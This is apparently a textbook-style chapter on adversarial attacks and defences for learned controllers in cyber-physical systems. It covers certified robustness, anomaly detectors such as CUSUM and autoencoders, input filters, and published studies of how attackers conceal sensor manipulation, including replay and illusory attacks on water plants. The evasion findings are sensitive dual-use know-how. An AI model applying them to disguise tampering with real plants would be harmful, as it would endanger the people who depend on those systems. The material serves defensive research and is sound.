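For a boiler or a robot, the most useful guarantee is that the plant never enters a dangerous state. One way to get it is to find an invariant set, a region of states that the plant cannot leave under any permitted disturbance. In the integrator loop with a gain of 2, the interval from −ε to ε is invariant under false readings of up to ε. For more complicated plants, engineers look for a Lyapunov function V, which acts like stored energy. It is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and falls at every step. All states with V below some level ρ form an invariant set.

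Dissipativity extends this idea to plants under constant disturbance. With d for the disturbance and e for the deviation from the target, it requires that

V(next state) − V(state) ≤ g² · |d|² − |e|²

Adding this up over a run shows that the sum of |e|² is at most V(start) + g² times the sum of |d|², so g limits how strongly the loop can amplify a disturbance.

Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, train a controller and its function V together. The attacker in their training searches for points where the proof fails:

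1. An older method based on linear matrix inequalities (LMIs) supplies a first controller and a quadratic V.
2. The program draws random states and disturbances from a box. It also runs PGD to find the points that most violate either the dissipativity condition or the requirement that V stay below ρ.
3. Training adjusts the controller and V to remove these violations. An extra term in the loss encourages the region to grow.
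4. When PGD has found no violations for several rounds, the program simulates runs that start outside the box and enlarges the box to include those that return to the target.
5. After training, a branch-and-bound program called α,β-CROWN checks both conditions over the whole region and searches for the largest ρ it can prove.

Only step 5 produces a certificate. In one experiment, PGD found no violation in a region of area 13.1, but the largest region the program could prove free of violations had an area of 12.5.

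The test system was a simulated inverted pendulum, 0.5 metres long and weighing 0.15 kilograms, with a motor limited to 0.75 newton-metres of torque. The controller had two internal states and eight neurons. In the first experiment, an outside torque of up to 0.075 newton-metres disturbed the pendulum. In the second, the motor's torque could differ from the commanded torque by up to 25%. The table gives the area of the certified region in radians × radians per second.

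| | Outside torque | Inaccurate motor |
|---|---|---|
| LMI method | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| α,β-CROWN, no training | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| Training V only | 10.8 | 7.1 |
| Training V and the controller | 12.5 | 8.1 |
| Total time for the last method | 32 minutes | 115 minutes |

The largest certified region was 78 times the size of the LMI region, but most of the gain came from better verification. Before any training, the new program certified a region for the original controller that was 51 times the size of the LMI region. Training the controller and V then enlarged it by about half.

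The amplification limit in the first experiment was also weak. A limit of g = 100 allows a constant torque of 0.075 to cause a typical deviation of up to 7.5, which is more than a full turn if all of it is in the angle. The useful part of the certificate is the proof that the pendulum stays in the region.

These certificates do not cover false sensor readings. The controller received the exact angle and speed in both experiments, and all the disturbances acted on the torque. The general form of the conditions would allow sensor errors, which would add variables to check, but Junnarkar and colleagues did not test this.

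For a controller without memory, a limit on how far false readings can move the action allows a certificate for disturbances at the motor to cover those readings too. A false reading affects the plant only by changing the action, so it has the same effect as a disturbance at the motor. Suppose the controller's torque changes by at most 5 newton-metres per radian of angle. An error of up to 0.015 radians (about 0.9°) in the measured angle then changes the torque by at most 0.075 newton-metres. A certificate for disturbances of up to that size would cover every sequence of such readings, including sequences that an attacker plans in advance. This argument does not apply directly to the pendulum controller in the experiments, which has memory, because a false reading could also corrupt its internal states.

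The certificate applies only to the model that Junnarkar and colleagues verified, a pendulum with known mass, length and friction, modeled in steps of 0.01 seconds. Size is also an obstacle, because the proof took up to two hours on a powerful desktop computer for a system with only four states, two for the pendulum and two for the controller. Humanoid has 376 inputs, so certifying a walking robot this way is still far from practical.

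### When a smoother controller is worse

Some tasks need a sharp response. For example, a vehicle may have to go from no braking to full braking as the measured distance to an obstacle falls by 0.2 metres. Somewhere in that range, an error of 0.1 metres must change the braking by at least half of full braking, however the controller is trained. The designer can make the response gentler only by having the vehicle start braking earlier. Averaging successive readings would also smooth the response, but it would delay the braking.

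On an unstable plant, too much smoothing can even help the attacker. Consider a plant whose deviation grows by 10% per step when nothing controls it:

x(t+1) = 1.1 · x(t) + 0.1 · u(t), with u(t) = −k · (x(t) + δ(t)) and |δ(t)| ≤ ε

The gain k must lie between 1 and 21 to keep the plant stable. Within that range, the largest deviation that an attacker can sustain is:

| Gain k | Largest sustained deviation |
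|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11ε |
| 2 | 2ε |
| 11 | 1.1ε |
| 20 | 20ε |

A penalty that lowers the gain from 20 to 11 makes this controller much safer. Lowering it further to 1.1 lets the attacker do ten times as much damage as at 11, even though each false reading moves the action less. Below a gain of 1, the plant's state diverges even without an attack. A walking robot is unstable in a similar way, which may partly explain why the largest penalty did so much harm on Hopper.

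The defender should therefore choose κ by its effect on the whole loop. How long the plant takes to recover from a push or a sudden change of setpoint is worth measuring alongside the two rewards. Using the threat model's separate limits εᵢ in the penalty also helps, because the controller can still respond quickly to sensors that the attacker cannot reach.

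## Detecting and cleaning manipulated inputs

Training can make a controller less sensitive to false readings, but the controller still acts on every reading it receives. Detectors and input filters work on the readings before they reach the controller. A detector compares each reading with a prediction and raises an alarm when the two differ too much. An input filter alters every reading to try to remove whatever an attacker has added. An operator can add either one to a controller already in service without retraining it.

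### From a prediction to an alarm

The simplest detector consists of a predictor, a residual and a threshold. The predictor supplies an expected value ŷ for each reading y, and the residual is the difference:

r(t) = y(t) − ŷ(t)

If a room is at 20.0 °C and the building's thermal model predicts that the heater will add 0.6 °C over the next ten minutes while the walls lose 0.2 °C, the predicted temperature is 20.4 °C. If the thermometer then reads 19.2 °C, the residual (the reading minus the prediction) is −1.2 °C. The detector raises an alarm when the size of the residual exceeds a threshold, which the defender sets from residuals recorded in normal operation. If those follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C, a threshold of 3.9 standard deviations (1.17 °C) gives a false alarm about once in 10,000 readings. The residual of −1.2 °C just exceeds this threshold, so the detector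 raises an alarm.

Gradient attacks usually move many inputs a little, so testing the sensors together makes them much easier to detect. Suppose 50 sensors have residuals with a standard deviation of 0.1 in normal operation, and an attacker shifts every reading by 0.1. Testing each sensor separately, with a combined false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, detects the attack at only about one step in 230. The defender can instead divide each residual by its standard deviation and sum the squares. This total averages 50 in normal operation and 100 under the attack. At the same false-alarm rate, the threshold is about 96, and the attack exceeds it at about half of all steps. These figures assume that the residuals are independent and the predictions are free of false data. The separate tests are still worth running because they are better at detecting one badly wrong reading when the other 49 are accurate.

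### Adding up small residuals

A single-step test ignores everything that happened before the current reading. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which dates from 1954, keeps a running total:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + |r(t)| − b)

The test subtracts the allowance b from the residual at each step, adds the result to a running total S, and raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. With b = 0.5 and h = 2, a steady residual of 1.0 adds 0.5 per step, so S reaches 2.5 and raises the alarm at the fifth step. A residual held at 0.5 never raises an alarm, so an attacker can avoid detection by this test by keeping the residual below the allowance.

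| Residual | Single-step test, threshold 1.5 | CUSUM, allowance 0.5, threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 for one step | Alarm at once | Alarm at once |
| 2.0 for one step | Alarm at once | No alarm |
| 1.0, held | No alarm | Alarm at step 5 |
| 0.6, held | No alarm | Alarm at step 21 |
| 0.5, held | No alarm | No alarm |

The allowance must exceed the average size of an ordinary residual, or noise alone will make the total climb. A lower allowance catches smaller attacks but causes more false alarms.

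CUSUM can also miss an attack when false readings distort the prediction they are compared with. Many detectors predict the next reading from an estimate of the plant's state, which they correct using the readings. Suppose a thermometer suddenly starts to read 1 °C too low in a room that holds its heat well. If the detector moves its estimate 5% of the way towards each new reading, the residual shrinks slowly (1.00, 0.95, 0.90 and so on), and the CUSUM above still raises an alarm at the fifth step. If it moves the estimate 10% of the way, the total peaks at 1.72 and never triggers an alarm, because the estimate shifts towards the false readings too quickly. Making smaller corrections, however, lets errors in the model build up and look like attacks.

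Normal residuals also vary with what the plant is doing. A single threshold has to be loose enough for the least predictable operating mode, which makes it too loose for the rest. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives each driving mode its own CUSUM threshold, which shortened the detection delay at the same or a lower false-alarm rate. Knowing more about the error distribution also speeds up detection. In *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the CUSUM version with the fullest knowledge of that distribution needed 3 samples to detect a change, while versions with less needed 5 and 8.

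### What false alarms cost

Even a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 produces about 86 false alarms a day if the controller makes 10 decisions per second, or 864,000 a day. If each false alarm stops the plant for ten seconds, the plant loses about 14 minutes a day. If a real attack comes once a year, the operator sees more than 31,000 false alarms for every true one and will probably have switched the detector off long before the attack.

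Keeping false alarms to one a month at this speed requires a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 26 million. A few hours of normal data are not enough to find the threshold that gives this rate. As with rare safety violations, it takes about three months without a false alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one a month. Extrapolating from a bell curve is quicker but risky, because real residuals tend to have more extreme values than the curve predicts.

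Plants that record their sensors less often can tolerate a higher rate of false alarms per time step. Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2018), in *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, aimed for one false alarm an hour on a simulated chemical plant that records its sensors every 36 seconds, or one per 100 time steps. Their algorithm lowers the detection threshold on sensors where an undetected attack would do the most harm and raises it on the least critical ones, which keeps the total number of false alarms about the same.

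### Detectors learned from normal data

If an engineer has no usable model of the plant, a learned detector can instead use a network trained only on recordings of normal operation.

Regression between sensors predicts each reading from the other readings taken at the same moment. Ghafouri and colleagues built such predictors for five safety-critical sensors, including those for reactor pressure and temperature. Each predictor used 36 other sensors and 9 control signals. They trained the predictors on simulations of 72 hours of operation from each of 20 starting conditions. Small neural networks predicted the readings more accurately than linear regression did. This method avoids the fading residual in the thermometer example, because the other sensors do not drift towards the false value. It cannot check a sensor that is unrelated to the rest, and it becomes less reliable as the attacker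 controls more sensors.

An autoencoder squeezes all the readings through a narrow layer of a network and then tries to reconstruct them. If x is the list of readings, the encoder f compresses it and the decoder g expands it again, and the detector's score is

‖x − g(f(x))‖²

An autoencoder trained on normal data reproduces familiar combinations of readings well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a high reconstruction error suggests an abnormal input. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) uses this error to flag abnormal drone flights. But an autoencoder with too much capacity can also reproduce false readings accurately, which keeps the error low.

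A sequence predictor is a learned version of the plant model that estimates the next state from the current state and the action. It can detect an attack in which every false reading looks normal by itself, if one of those readings could not have followed from the last action.

Learned detectors can capture relationships that nobody has written down, and they can work on camera images, for which no simple equation exists. Physical models work better in conditions missing from the training data. A heat-loss equation still holds in a record-cold winter, whereas a detector trained on mild winters may raise false alarms. A larger network isn't necessarily a better detector. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) used only an average over the episode and a measure of similarity to the training data, and it matched or beat more complex detectors with about one six-hundredth of the computation.

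### Detection rates and delays

The most systematic comparisons use faults instead of attacks. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested 15 detectors on trained controllers for six simulated tasks, including three walking or running robots. The faults were noisy sensors, sensors that dropped to zero, a sudden shift in all readings and a stuck actuator. The delays in the table are for a threshold that flags about 5% of clean steps, while the middle column is for one set to catch 95% of faulty steps.

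| Detector | Clean steps flagged when 95% of faulty steps are caught | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on raw readings | 51% | 182.5 |
| Autoencoder | 33% | 30.7 |
| One-step prediction error | 24% | 11.8 |
| Ensemble of prediction models | 22% | 12.5 |
| Calibrated transition score (ACTI) | 13% | 11.1 |

CUSUM's poor result is weak evidence against the method itself, because this version added up how far each reading was from its long-run average instead of from a prediction, and a walking robot's joints are nearly always away from their average. The best detector, ACTI, used a prediction model too. It compared each step's score with the normal score for the same moment in a run and averaged the last 20 results. For moderately severe faults, this averaging increased the detection delay from 2.2 steps to 6.2 but separated faulty steps from clean ones more accurately.

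Even the best of these false-alarm rates is far too high for continuous use. At 10 decisions per second, a detector that flags 13% of clean steps would raise about 110,000 false alarms a day. An operator would have to require many suspicious steps in a row before raising an alarm, or accept that the detector will miss more manipulated inputs.

The choice of threshold can matter as much as the choice of detector. In an earlier comparison on a simulated lunar lander, *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) set the alarm threshold for the ensemble of prediction models at the highest score the ensemble had produced on clean test data. The ensemble was better than the other seven detectors at ranking faulty steps above clean ones, but it took an average of 272 steps, out of a possible 334, to raise an alarm. The same type of detector needed 12.5 steps in the later study, which used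 a looser threshold and a different mix of tasks and faults.

Testers may also overestimate how well a detector catches faults that start midway through a run, because prediction errors often grow towards the end of a run even when nothing is wrong. In the November study, Mittag and colleagues pretended that a fault had begun partway through clean runs, and 8 of the 15 detectors appeared to detect it. Testers can avoid this mistake by comparing each faulty step with the same step of a clean run that has the same starting conditions.

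Results on deliberate attacks are fewer and harder to compare. In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), three types of network caught 56%, 80% and 91% of attacks on a drone's guidance controller. The best, an LSTM, was also fast enough to check every time step. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested two detectors on 1,000 altered observations per attack from three Atari games, and in most cases they caught over 70% of the observations altered with FGSM. To judge whether a detector is usable, an operator also needs its false-alarm rate. Wu and colleagues describe a detector that is less sensitive to infrequent or targeted attacks and may produce many false alarms in short tasks, where it has few actions to analyze.

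In *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm that reaches for a target while avoiding a person's moving arm. The attacker replaces the live camera images with earlier recordings, which look normal, so the defender adds a small secret random signal to every command. Only live images show the arm responding to this signal. One network condenses each image into 64 numbers, and another predicts the next four sets of numbers from the commands actually sent. The detector accumulates the differences between the predicted and observed numbers and converts them into a probability of attack.

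The detector caught the replayed images in 29 of 30 episodes, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds, or about 37 camera frames. In the remaining episode, it raised an alarm both before and during the attack. Without the secret signal, it caught no attacks. It also raised an alarm in 6 of 30 clean episodes, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate from about 8% to 39%. An attacker who computes small changes to live images would leave most of the arm's response visible, so these results don't predict how well the detector would find a gradient-based attack.

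A detector can also be too slow to use. The fastest ones in the November comparison took a few microseconds or less per step, but one that extracts hundreds of statistics from recent readings took about 18 milliseconds, which is too long for a robot that samples every 10 milliseconds.

### What to do after an alarm

Detecting an attack protects a system only if the system then responds. In *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found only 30 relevant papers on recovery from 2014 to 2023, and noted that there is far more research on detection. They divide recovery methods into those that keep the system's usual controller and correct its input, and those that switch to a controller built for recovery.

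Holding the last trusted value is the easiest way to correct a manipulated reading. It works for a few steps on a slow plant, such as a building, but it can be dangerous on an unstable one. For example, if the reading freezes at a deviation of 1 on the plant whose deviation grows by 10% per step, a controller with a gain of 11 keeps applying the same control action. The true deviation goes from 1 to 0, then to −1.1, −2.3 and −3.6.

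Replacing a suspect reading with an estimate works better. If one of several redundant thermometers is suspect, the system can ignore it and use the others. Without redundant sensors, a model can estimate the current state from the last trusted state and the known actions. On the same unstable plant, any error in the starting estimate doubles about every seven steps, so the estimate is useful only briefly.

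Slowing down gives the operator time and reduces the damage that a wrong action can do. Parameshwaran and colleagues bring the robot arm to a gentle stop using its joint sensors, which they assume the attacker cannot reach. The robot came within 3 centimetres of the person's arm in 20 of 30 attacked episodes without the stop, and in none with it. In two of the 30 episodes, the robot arm stopped before the attack began. An aeroplane cannot stop in flight, so the system may have to hand over to a fallback controller.

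False alarms also trigger the defender's response. Replacing a true reading with an old one gives the controller a false reading, just as an attacker would, so the defender has to test the response on runs without an attack.

### Filtering every reading

An input filter needs no alarm because it treats all readings alike. Filters rely on different assumptions about what an attack looks like.

A moving average replaces each reading with the mean of the last few. With three readings, an error that alternates between +ε and −ε shrinks to a third of its size, but a constant error passes through unchanged. A median filter takes the middle value of the last few readings. With five readings, it can filter out up to two extreme values, but it also leaves a constant error unchanged. Quantisation rounds readings to a fixed set of levels, which erases small changes unless the reading lies near a boundary.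 With 4 bits there are 16 levels, so the levels between −1 and 1 are about 0.13 apart, and rounding can introduce an error of up to 0.067. Added noise can mask a carefully chosen error pattern if the controller tolerates the noise. Outlier clipping limits any reading that lies unusually far from typical values, but it can also alter readings from a rapid, genuine movement.

Filters that use past readings also delay the controller's response. On a steadily changing signal, an average of three readings lags by one step and a median of five lags by two. In the integrator loop, where the state moves by 0.1 times the action, the delay reduces the largest gain at which the loop stays stable:

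| Readings averaged | Largest stable gain |
|---|---|
| 1 (no filter) | 20 |
| 3 | 15 |
| 5 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 4.9 |

A loop with a gain of 12 is stable without a filter but unstable with one that averages five readings, even if nobody attacks it. Engineers allow for the delay that filtering adds when they tune a PID controller, but a learned controller trained without the filter has not adapted to that delay.

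### The RoAd-RL benchmark

In June 2026, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön published a benchmark called *RoAd-RL*. They trained controllers with three algorithms (DQN, PPO and SAC) on each of two simulated tasks, landing a spacecraft in LunarLander and driving in traffic in Highway. They tested each of the six controllers with no attack and under three attacks: FGSM, PGD and JSMA, which changes only the most influential inputs. They ran each of these tests with no defence and with each of seven defences, giving 6 × 4 × 8 = 192 configurations. Each configuration ran for 600 episodes, split evenly over five attack budgets (0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05).

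The score is the area under the curve of total reward against budget, divided by the corresponding area for the undefended controller without an attack. A score of 1.0 means no loss, and a negative score means the average reward fell below zero. Because the score averages over budgets, it can hide a collapse in reward at the largest one. For example, rewards of 100, 100, 90, 60 and 20 at the five budgets would give a score of 0.62.

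The table gives the scores for the DQN and SAC controllers. The average covers three readings and the median covers five. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, and quantisation uses 4 bits. The detector compares each reading with recent ones and replaces a suspicious reading with the last one it classified as clean.

| Controller, attack | No defence | Noise | Quantised | Average | Median | Clipped | Detector |
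|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander DQN, FGSM | 0.793 | 0.728 | 0.547 | 0.805 | 0.794 | −0.453 | −2.018 |
| LunarLander DQN, PGD | 0.848 | 0.804 | 0.429 | 0.871 | 0.847 | −0.467 | −2.019 |
| LunarLander DQN, JSMA | 0.920 | 0.813 | 0.431 | 0.885 | 0.886 | −0.499 | −2.027 |
| LunarLander SAC, FGSM | 0.967 | 0.827 | 0.387 | 0.970 | 0.968 | −0.862 | −0.633 |
| LunarLander SAC, PGD | 0.590 | 0.556 | 0.346 | 0.752 | 0.656 | −0.846 | −0.634 |
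| LunarLander SAC, JSMA | 0.802 | 0.663 | 0.285 | 0.837 | 0.819 | −0.851 | −0.737 |
| Highway DQN, FGSM | 0.969 | 0.965 | 0.933 | 0.964 | 0.953 | 0.983 | 0.979 |
| Highway DQN, PGD | 0.989 | 0.987 | 0.911 | 0.993 | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.979 |
| Highway DQN, JSMA | 1.001 | 0.998 | 0.938 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.984 | 0.979 |
| Highway SAC, FGSM | 1.002 | 1.001 | 0.987 | 0.541 | 0.530 | 0.318 | 0.153 |
| Highway SAC, PGD | 1.004 | 1.003 | 0.979 | 0.530 | 0.546 | 0.302 | 0.170 |
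| Highway SAC, JSMA | 1.003 | 1.002 | 0.982 | 0.547 | 0.549 | 0.314 | 0.166 |

The moving average produced the only large gain, raising the LunarLander SAC controller's score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752. Its other gains on LunarLander were at most 0.035, and it slightly lowered one score.

The detector lowered the score from 0.590 to −0.634. With the detector, the DQN controller's scores hardly differ between attacks, which suggests that the detector itself caused the drop. A descending lander never returns to its earlier readings, so a detector that treats change as suspicious may freeze the reading while the lander keeps falling.

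On Highway, the attacks did not harm the SAC controller, but the moving average nearly halved its score. The median, clipping and the detector, which also depend on past readings, lowered the score too, while noise and quantisation, which treat each reading separately, barely changed it. Delayed or outdated readings would explain this pattern. Mohan and colleagues likewise blame distortions from defences that carry information between steps. The controllers had trained without any filter, and training them with one might reduce the drop in score.

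The PPO results are of little use. On LunarLander, PPO's best average training reward was 122.5, compared with 273.4 for DQN and 286.0 for SAC, and attacks often raised its score. On Highway, PPO scored 1.000 under every attack and defence in the published table, so its actions may hardly have depended on its readings.

All the attacks used only the controller's gradient, and the defence then processed the altered reading. An attacker who knew about the moving average could hold the same error for three steps, and the filter would not reduce it. The gains in the table are therefore best-case figures, but the damage caused by the defences themselves occurs even without an attack.

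### Averaging several filters

If filters make different mistakes, averaging their outputs might cancel some of the mistakes. *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a DQN driving controller. Its ensemble averages three versions of each observation: one with added noise, one reconstructed by an autoencoder, and one reduced to its main patterns of variation by principal component analysis (PCA). The table shows the average reward and collision rate over 100 episodes of each task.

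| | Highway: reward / collisions | Merging: reward / collisions |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 30.63 / 0.03 | 11.93 / 0.01 |
| FGSM, no defence | 5.87 / 0.50 | 2.90 / 0.69 |
| FGSM, noise | 6.57 / 0.25 | 7.85 / 0.39 |
| FGSM, autoencoder | 6.94 / 0.24 | 7.83 / 0.39 |
| FGSM, PCA | 7.15 / 0.26 | 8.07 / 0.39 |
| FGSM, ensemble | 18.38 / 0.09 | 11.49 / 0.02 |

On the highway, the ensemble more than doubled the reward of the best single filter and cut collisions from 50% of episodes to 9%. FGSM harmed this controller far more than it harmed the DQN controller in *RoAd-RL*, although both studies used the same driving simulator, so the controllers or the attack budgets probably differed. None of the three filters uses past readings, so the ensemble adds no delay. But the experiment covers only one controller and a one-step attack aimed at the unfiltered network, and the tables don't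 report how the ensemble performs without an attack. An attacker who knows about the ensemble can also include it in the gradient calculation, because averaging, PCA and the autoencoder are all differentiable.

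## What a detector cannot catch

A detector can be attacked in the same way as the controller it protects. It turns readings into a score, and an attacker who knows how it computes the score can search for readings that mislead the controller but still score as normal. Training the detector on normal data does not prevent this, because that data contains no harmful readings that look normal.

Regression between sensors makes the attacker's problem easy to write down. If fᵢ is the function that predicts sensor i from the others and τᵢ is its threshold, the attacker wants to move one critical reading as far as possible while the reported readings y still satisfy

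|yᵢ − fᵢ(the other readings)| ≤ τᵢ for every sensor i

Suppose a room has three thermometers, the detector predicts each reading as the average of the other two, and every threshold τ is 0.5 °C. Ignoring noise, an attacker who controls one thermometer can falsify its reading by up to 0.5 °C. Controlling a second thermometer raises this limit only to 0.67 °C, because the remaining accurate thermometer limits how far the other two can be falsified. An attacker who controls all three can report any temperature by making the readings agree.

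*Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* proves that finding the best attack of this kind is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. A less effective attack may still be enough, however. In the paper's simulated chemical plant, a falsified sensor took about two hours to drive the reactor past its pressure limit of 3,000 kilopascals, where it could explode. The neural networks predicted normal readings more accurately than linear regression, but they often let an attacker hide much larger errors. This is likely because small changes to a network's inputs can change its prediction a lot, so an attacker who alters those inputs can pull the prediction towards the false value.

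The paper's defence shifts the thresholds between sensors. It treats choosing them as a game in which the defender moves first and the attacker replies with the most damaging attack that raises no alarm. The defender recalculates this reply after every adjustment. The defence considerably reduced the errors an attacker could hide, but it never retrains the predictors, and Ghafouri and colleagues tested it only on linear regression, which was already the less vulnerable model.

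### Fooling a neural detector and a rule checker together

Many plants also check their readings against fixed rules. *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested whether an attacker could get past both these rules and a learned detector, using data from two working testbeds in Singapore, a water-treatment plant and a water-distribution network. The detector was an LSTM that predicted the next readings, followed by a CUSUM test on the prediction errors. The attacker knew the LSTM's weights and altered the data to make attacks look normal and normal operation look like an attack.

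| Data altered | Treatment: accuracy / attacks caught / alarms that were correct | Distribution: accuracy / attacks caught / alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% / 86% / 96% | 71% / 70% / 62% |
| Sensors, by 1% | 52% / 53% / 62% | 53% / 65% / 43% |
| Sensors, by 10% | 49% / 58% / 65% | 50% / 67% / 42% |
| Sensors by 10%, plus valves and pumps | 29% / 84% / 12% | 32% / 95% / 33% |

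Jia and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of over 50%. In percentage points, the strongest attack lowered accuracy by 61 at one site and 39 at the other, an average of just under 50. But accuracy counts both missed attacks and false alarms. In the bottom row, the treatment plant's detector still caught 84% of the attacked time steps, and its accuracy fell because seven out of eight alarms were false. The 1% changes to the sensors hid far more of the attacked steps, cutting the share it caught from 86% to 53%. The middle figure in each cell is therefore the most relevant for a defender worried about hidden attacks.

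The rule checker did better at first, catching 88% of the altered data. It had 23 rules for the treatment plant, such as one that requires the inlet valve to be open 12 seconds after the tank falls to 500 millimetres. The attacker then searched for combinations of valve and pump states that satisfied the rules, learning only whether each attempt passed. The resulting data passed the rule checker and still cut the neural detector's accuracy to 40%. The distribution network had no rule checker to test. Jia and colleagues altered recorded data and did not investigate whether such an attack could break a plant.

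They then left the detector as it was and trained separate classifiers, a small neural network and a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), to tell attacked samples from original data. Both were at least 99% accurate on the kind of change they had trained on. On the treatment plant, a neural network trained on 10% sensor changes did no better than chance on 1% changes. A random forest trained on the 1% changes was 99% accurate on every kind tested, so it makes sense to train on the smallest changes that matter. However, none of these attacks took the new classifiers into account, and an attacker who knew about them could search for changes that would also evade them.

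### How many sensors the attacker needs

*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) studied two autoencoders, which flag readings they cannot reproduce accurately. One protected a simulated water network with 43 sensors, and the other protected the same distribution testbed, with 82 sensors in use. Each had a false-alarm rate of about 1%. The attacker altered readings on their way to the detector to conceal a problem already under way in the plant.

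The best-informed attacker knew the detector's network, its thresholds and the normal range of every sensor. A less informed attacker had recordings of normal operation but knew only the detector's general type. A third attacker replayed old readings from the same time of day. The table shows the share of attacked time steps that the detector still caught.

| | Simulated network | Testbed |
|---|---|---|
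| No concealment | 60% | 68% |
| All sensors: replay | 0% | 7% |
| All sensors: detector known | 14% | 7% |
| All sensors: detector unknown | 14% | 31% |
| One local controller's sensors: replay | 36% | 64% |
| One local controller's sensors: detector known | 34% | 12% |
| One local controller's sensors: detector unknown | 34% | 36% |

Replay was the best attack when the attacker controlled every sensor, and it required no knowledge of the detector. In the simulated network, however, replaying only some of the sensors generally set off more alarms than leaving the data alone, until the attacker controlled 40 of the 43. The autoencoder had learned how readings such as pump pressure and flow vary together, and an old pressure reading does not match the current flow. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails below about 95% of the sensors, but their results are more mixed. Replaying the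 sensors of one local controller cut detection to 36% in the simulated network and barely changed it in the testbed.

Keeping the detector secret gave limited protection. An attacker who didn't know the detector and had only 16 hours of recordings from the testbed still reduced its detection rate to 24%. The same method worked on detectors built from LSTMs and convolutional networks. In a live trial, the testbed's detector detected four of five physical manipulations when they were not concealed, and none when either of the computed attacks concealed them.

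Adversarial training, the usual remedy for a vulnerable network, has no obvious equivalent for the detector. Erba and colleagues point out that the detector trains only on normal data, so it has no attacks to learn from. A learned controller has one advantage over these water systems. If it reads the same copy of the data as the detector, a false reading has to mislead the controller and get past the detector at the same time. An attacker who can send a separate copy to each avoids that difficulty.

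### The limit for every possible detector

Better detectors might catch the attacks on water systems. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, asked what even a perfect detector would miss. A detector can use only the history h of observations and actions. Let P(h) be the probability of a history in normal operation and Q(h) its probability under attack. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

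D = Σ P(h) · log [P(h) / Q(h)]

If a detector raises a false alarm with probability α and misses an attack with probability β, then

α · log [α / (1 − β)] + (1 − α) · log [(1 − α) / β] ≤ D

This inequality holds for every detector, however large its network. When D is zero, the detection rate 1 − β must equal the false-alarm rate α, so an alarm carries no information. With natural logarithms and a false-alarm rate of 3%, a divergence of 0.05 limits the detection rate to about 12%, and a divergence of 0.5 limits it to about 47%. But divergence adds up over independent runs. An attack with a divergence of 0.05 per run reaches 5 after a hundred runs, and the bound then allows a detection rate of 99.5%. Only an attack with zero divergence therefore stays hidden however many runs the defender observes.

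Franzmeyer and colleagues use a one-step task to show how staying undetected limits an attacker. The plant starts in state A with probability 1/3 or state B with probability 2/3, and the controller must choose the right action for that state. The returns in the paper are consistent with a reward of 2 for the right action in state A, 1/2 for the right action in state B, and 0 for a wrong action. Without an attack, the average return is 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1.

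An attacker who cares only about damage always reports the wrong state, and the return falls to 0. But the controller then sees state A in two thirds of runs instead of one third. In 20 runs, the defender would expect to see state A about 7 times but would see it about 13 times.

To avoid detection, the attacker must report A in 1/3 of runs and B in 2/3. It can do this by reporting B whenever the state is A, and reporting A in half of the runs where the state is B. The probability of a report of A is then 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, as required. The controller chooses correctly only when the state is B and the report is true, which happens in a third of runs and earns 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, so avoiding detection reduces the damage by 1/6.

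When no detector can catch an attack, relying less on the exposed sensor can still help. In the example, a controller that ignored its sensor and always took the action for state A would earn 2/3 whatever the attacker reported. That is worse than 1 but four times the return under the hidden attack.

### Hidden attacks on simulated controllers

Franzmeyer and colleagues built fully undetectable and nearly undetectable attacks for four standard simulated tasks. In the fully undetectable version, the controller receives readings from an imaginary copy of the plant that responds normally to every action, while the real plant behaves differently. In the nearly undetectable version, a learned adversary generates the readings and loses reward when they depart from the plant's normal behaviour. The defender used a detector based on a learned model of the plant, with a CUSUM rule set to raise a false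 alarm in 3% of episodes. The table gives the controller's reward, followed by the share of episodes in which the detector raised an alarm.

| | No attack | Ordinary learned adversary | Nearly undetectable | Fully undetectable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 / 3% | −1,387 / 100% | −980 / 4% | −1,205 / 3% |
| CartPole | 500 / 3% | 9 / 100% | 11 / 4% | 30 / 3% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 / 3% | −1,644 / 100% | −241 / 0% | 6 / 3% |
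| Hopper | 958 / 3% | −762 / 96% | −261 / 2% | 679 / 3% |

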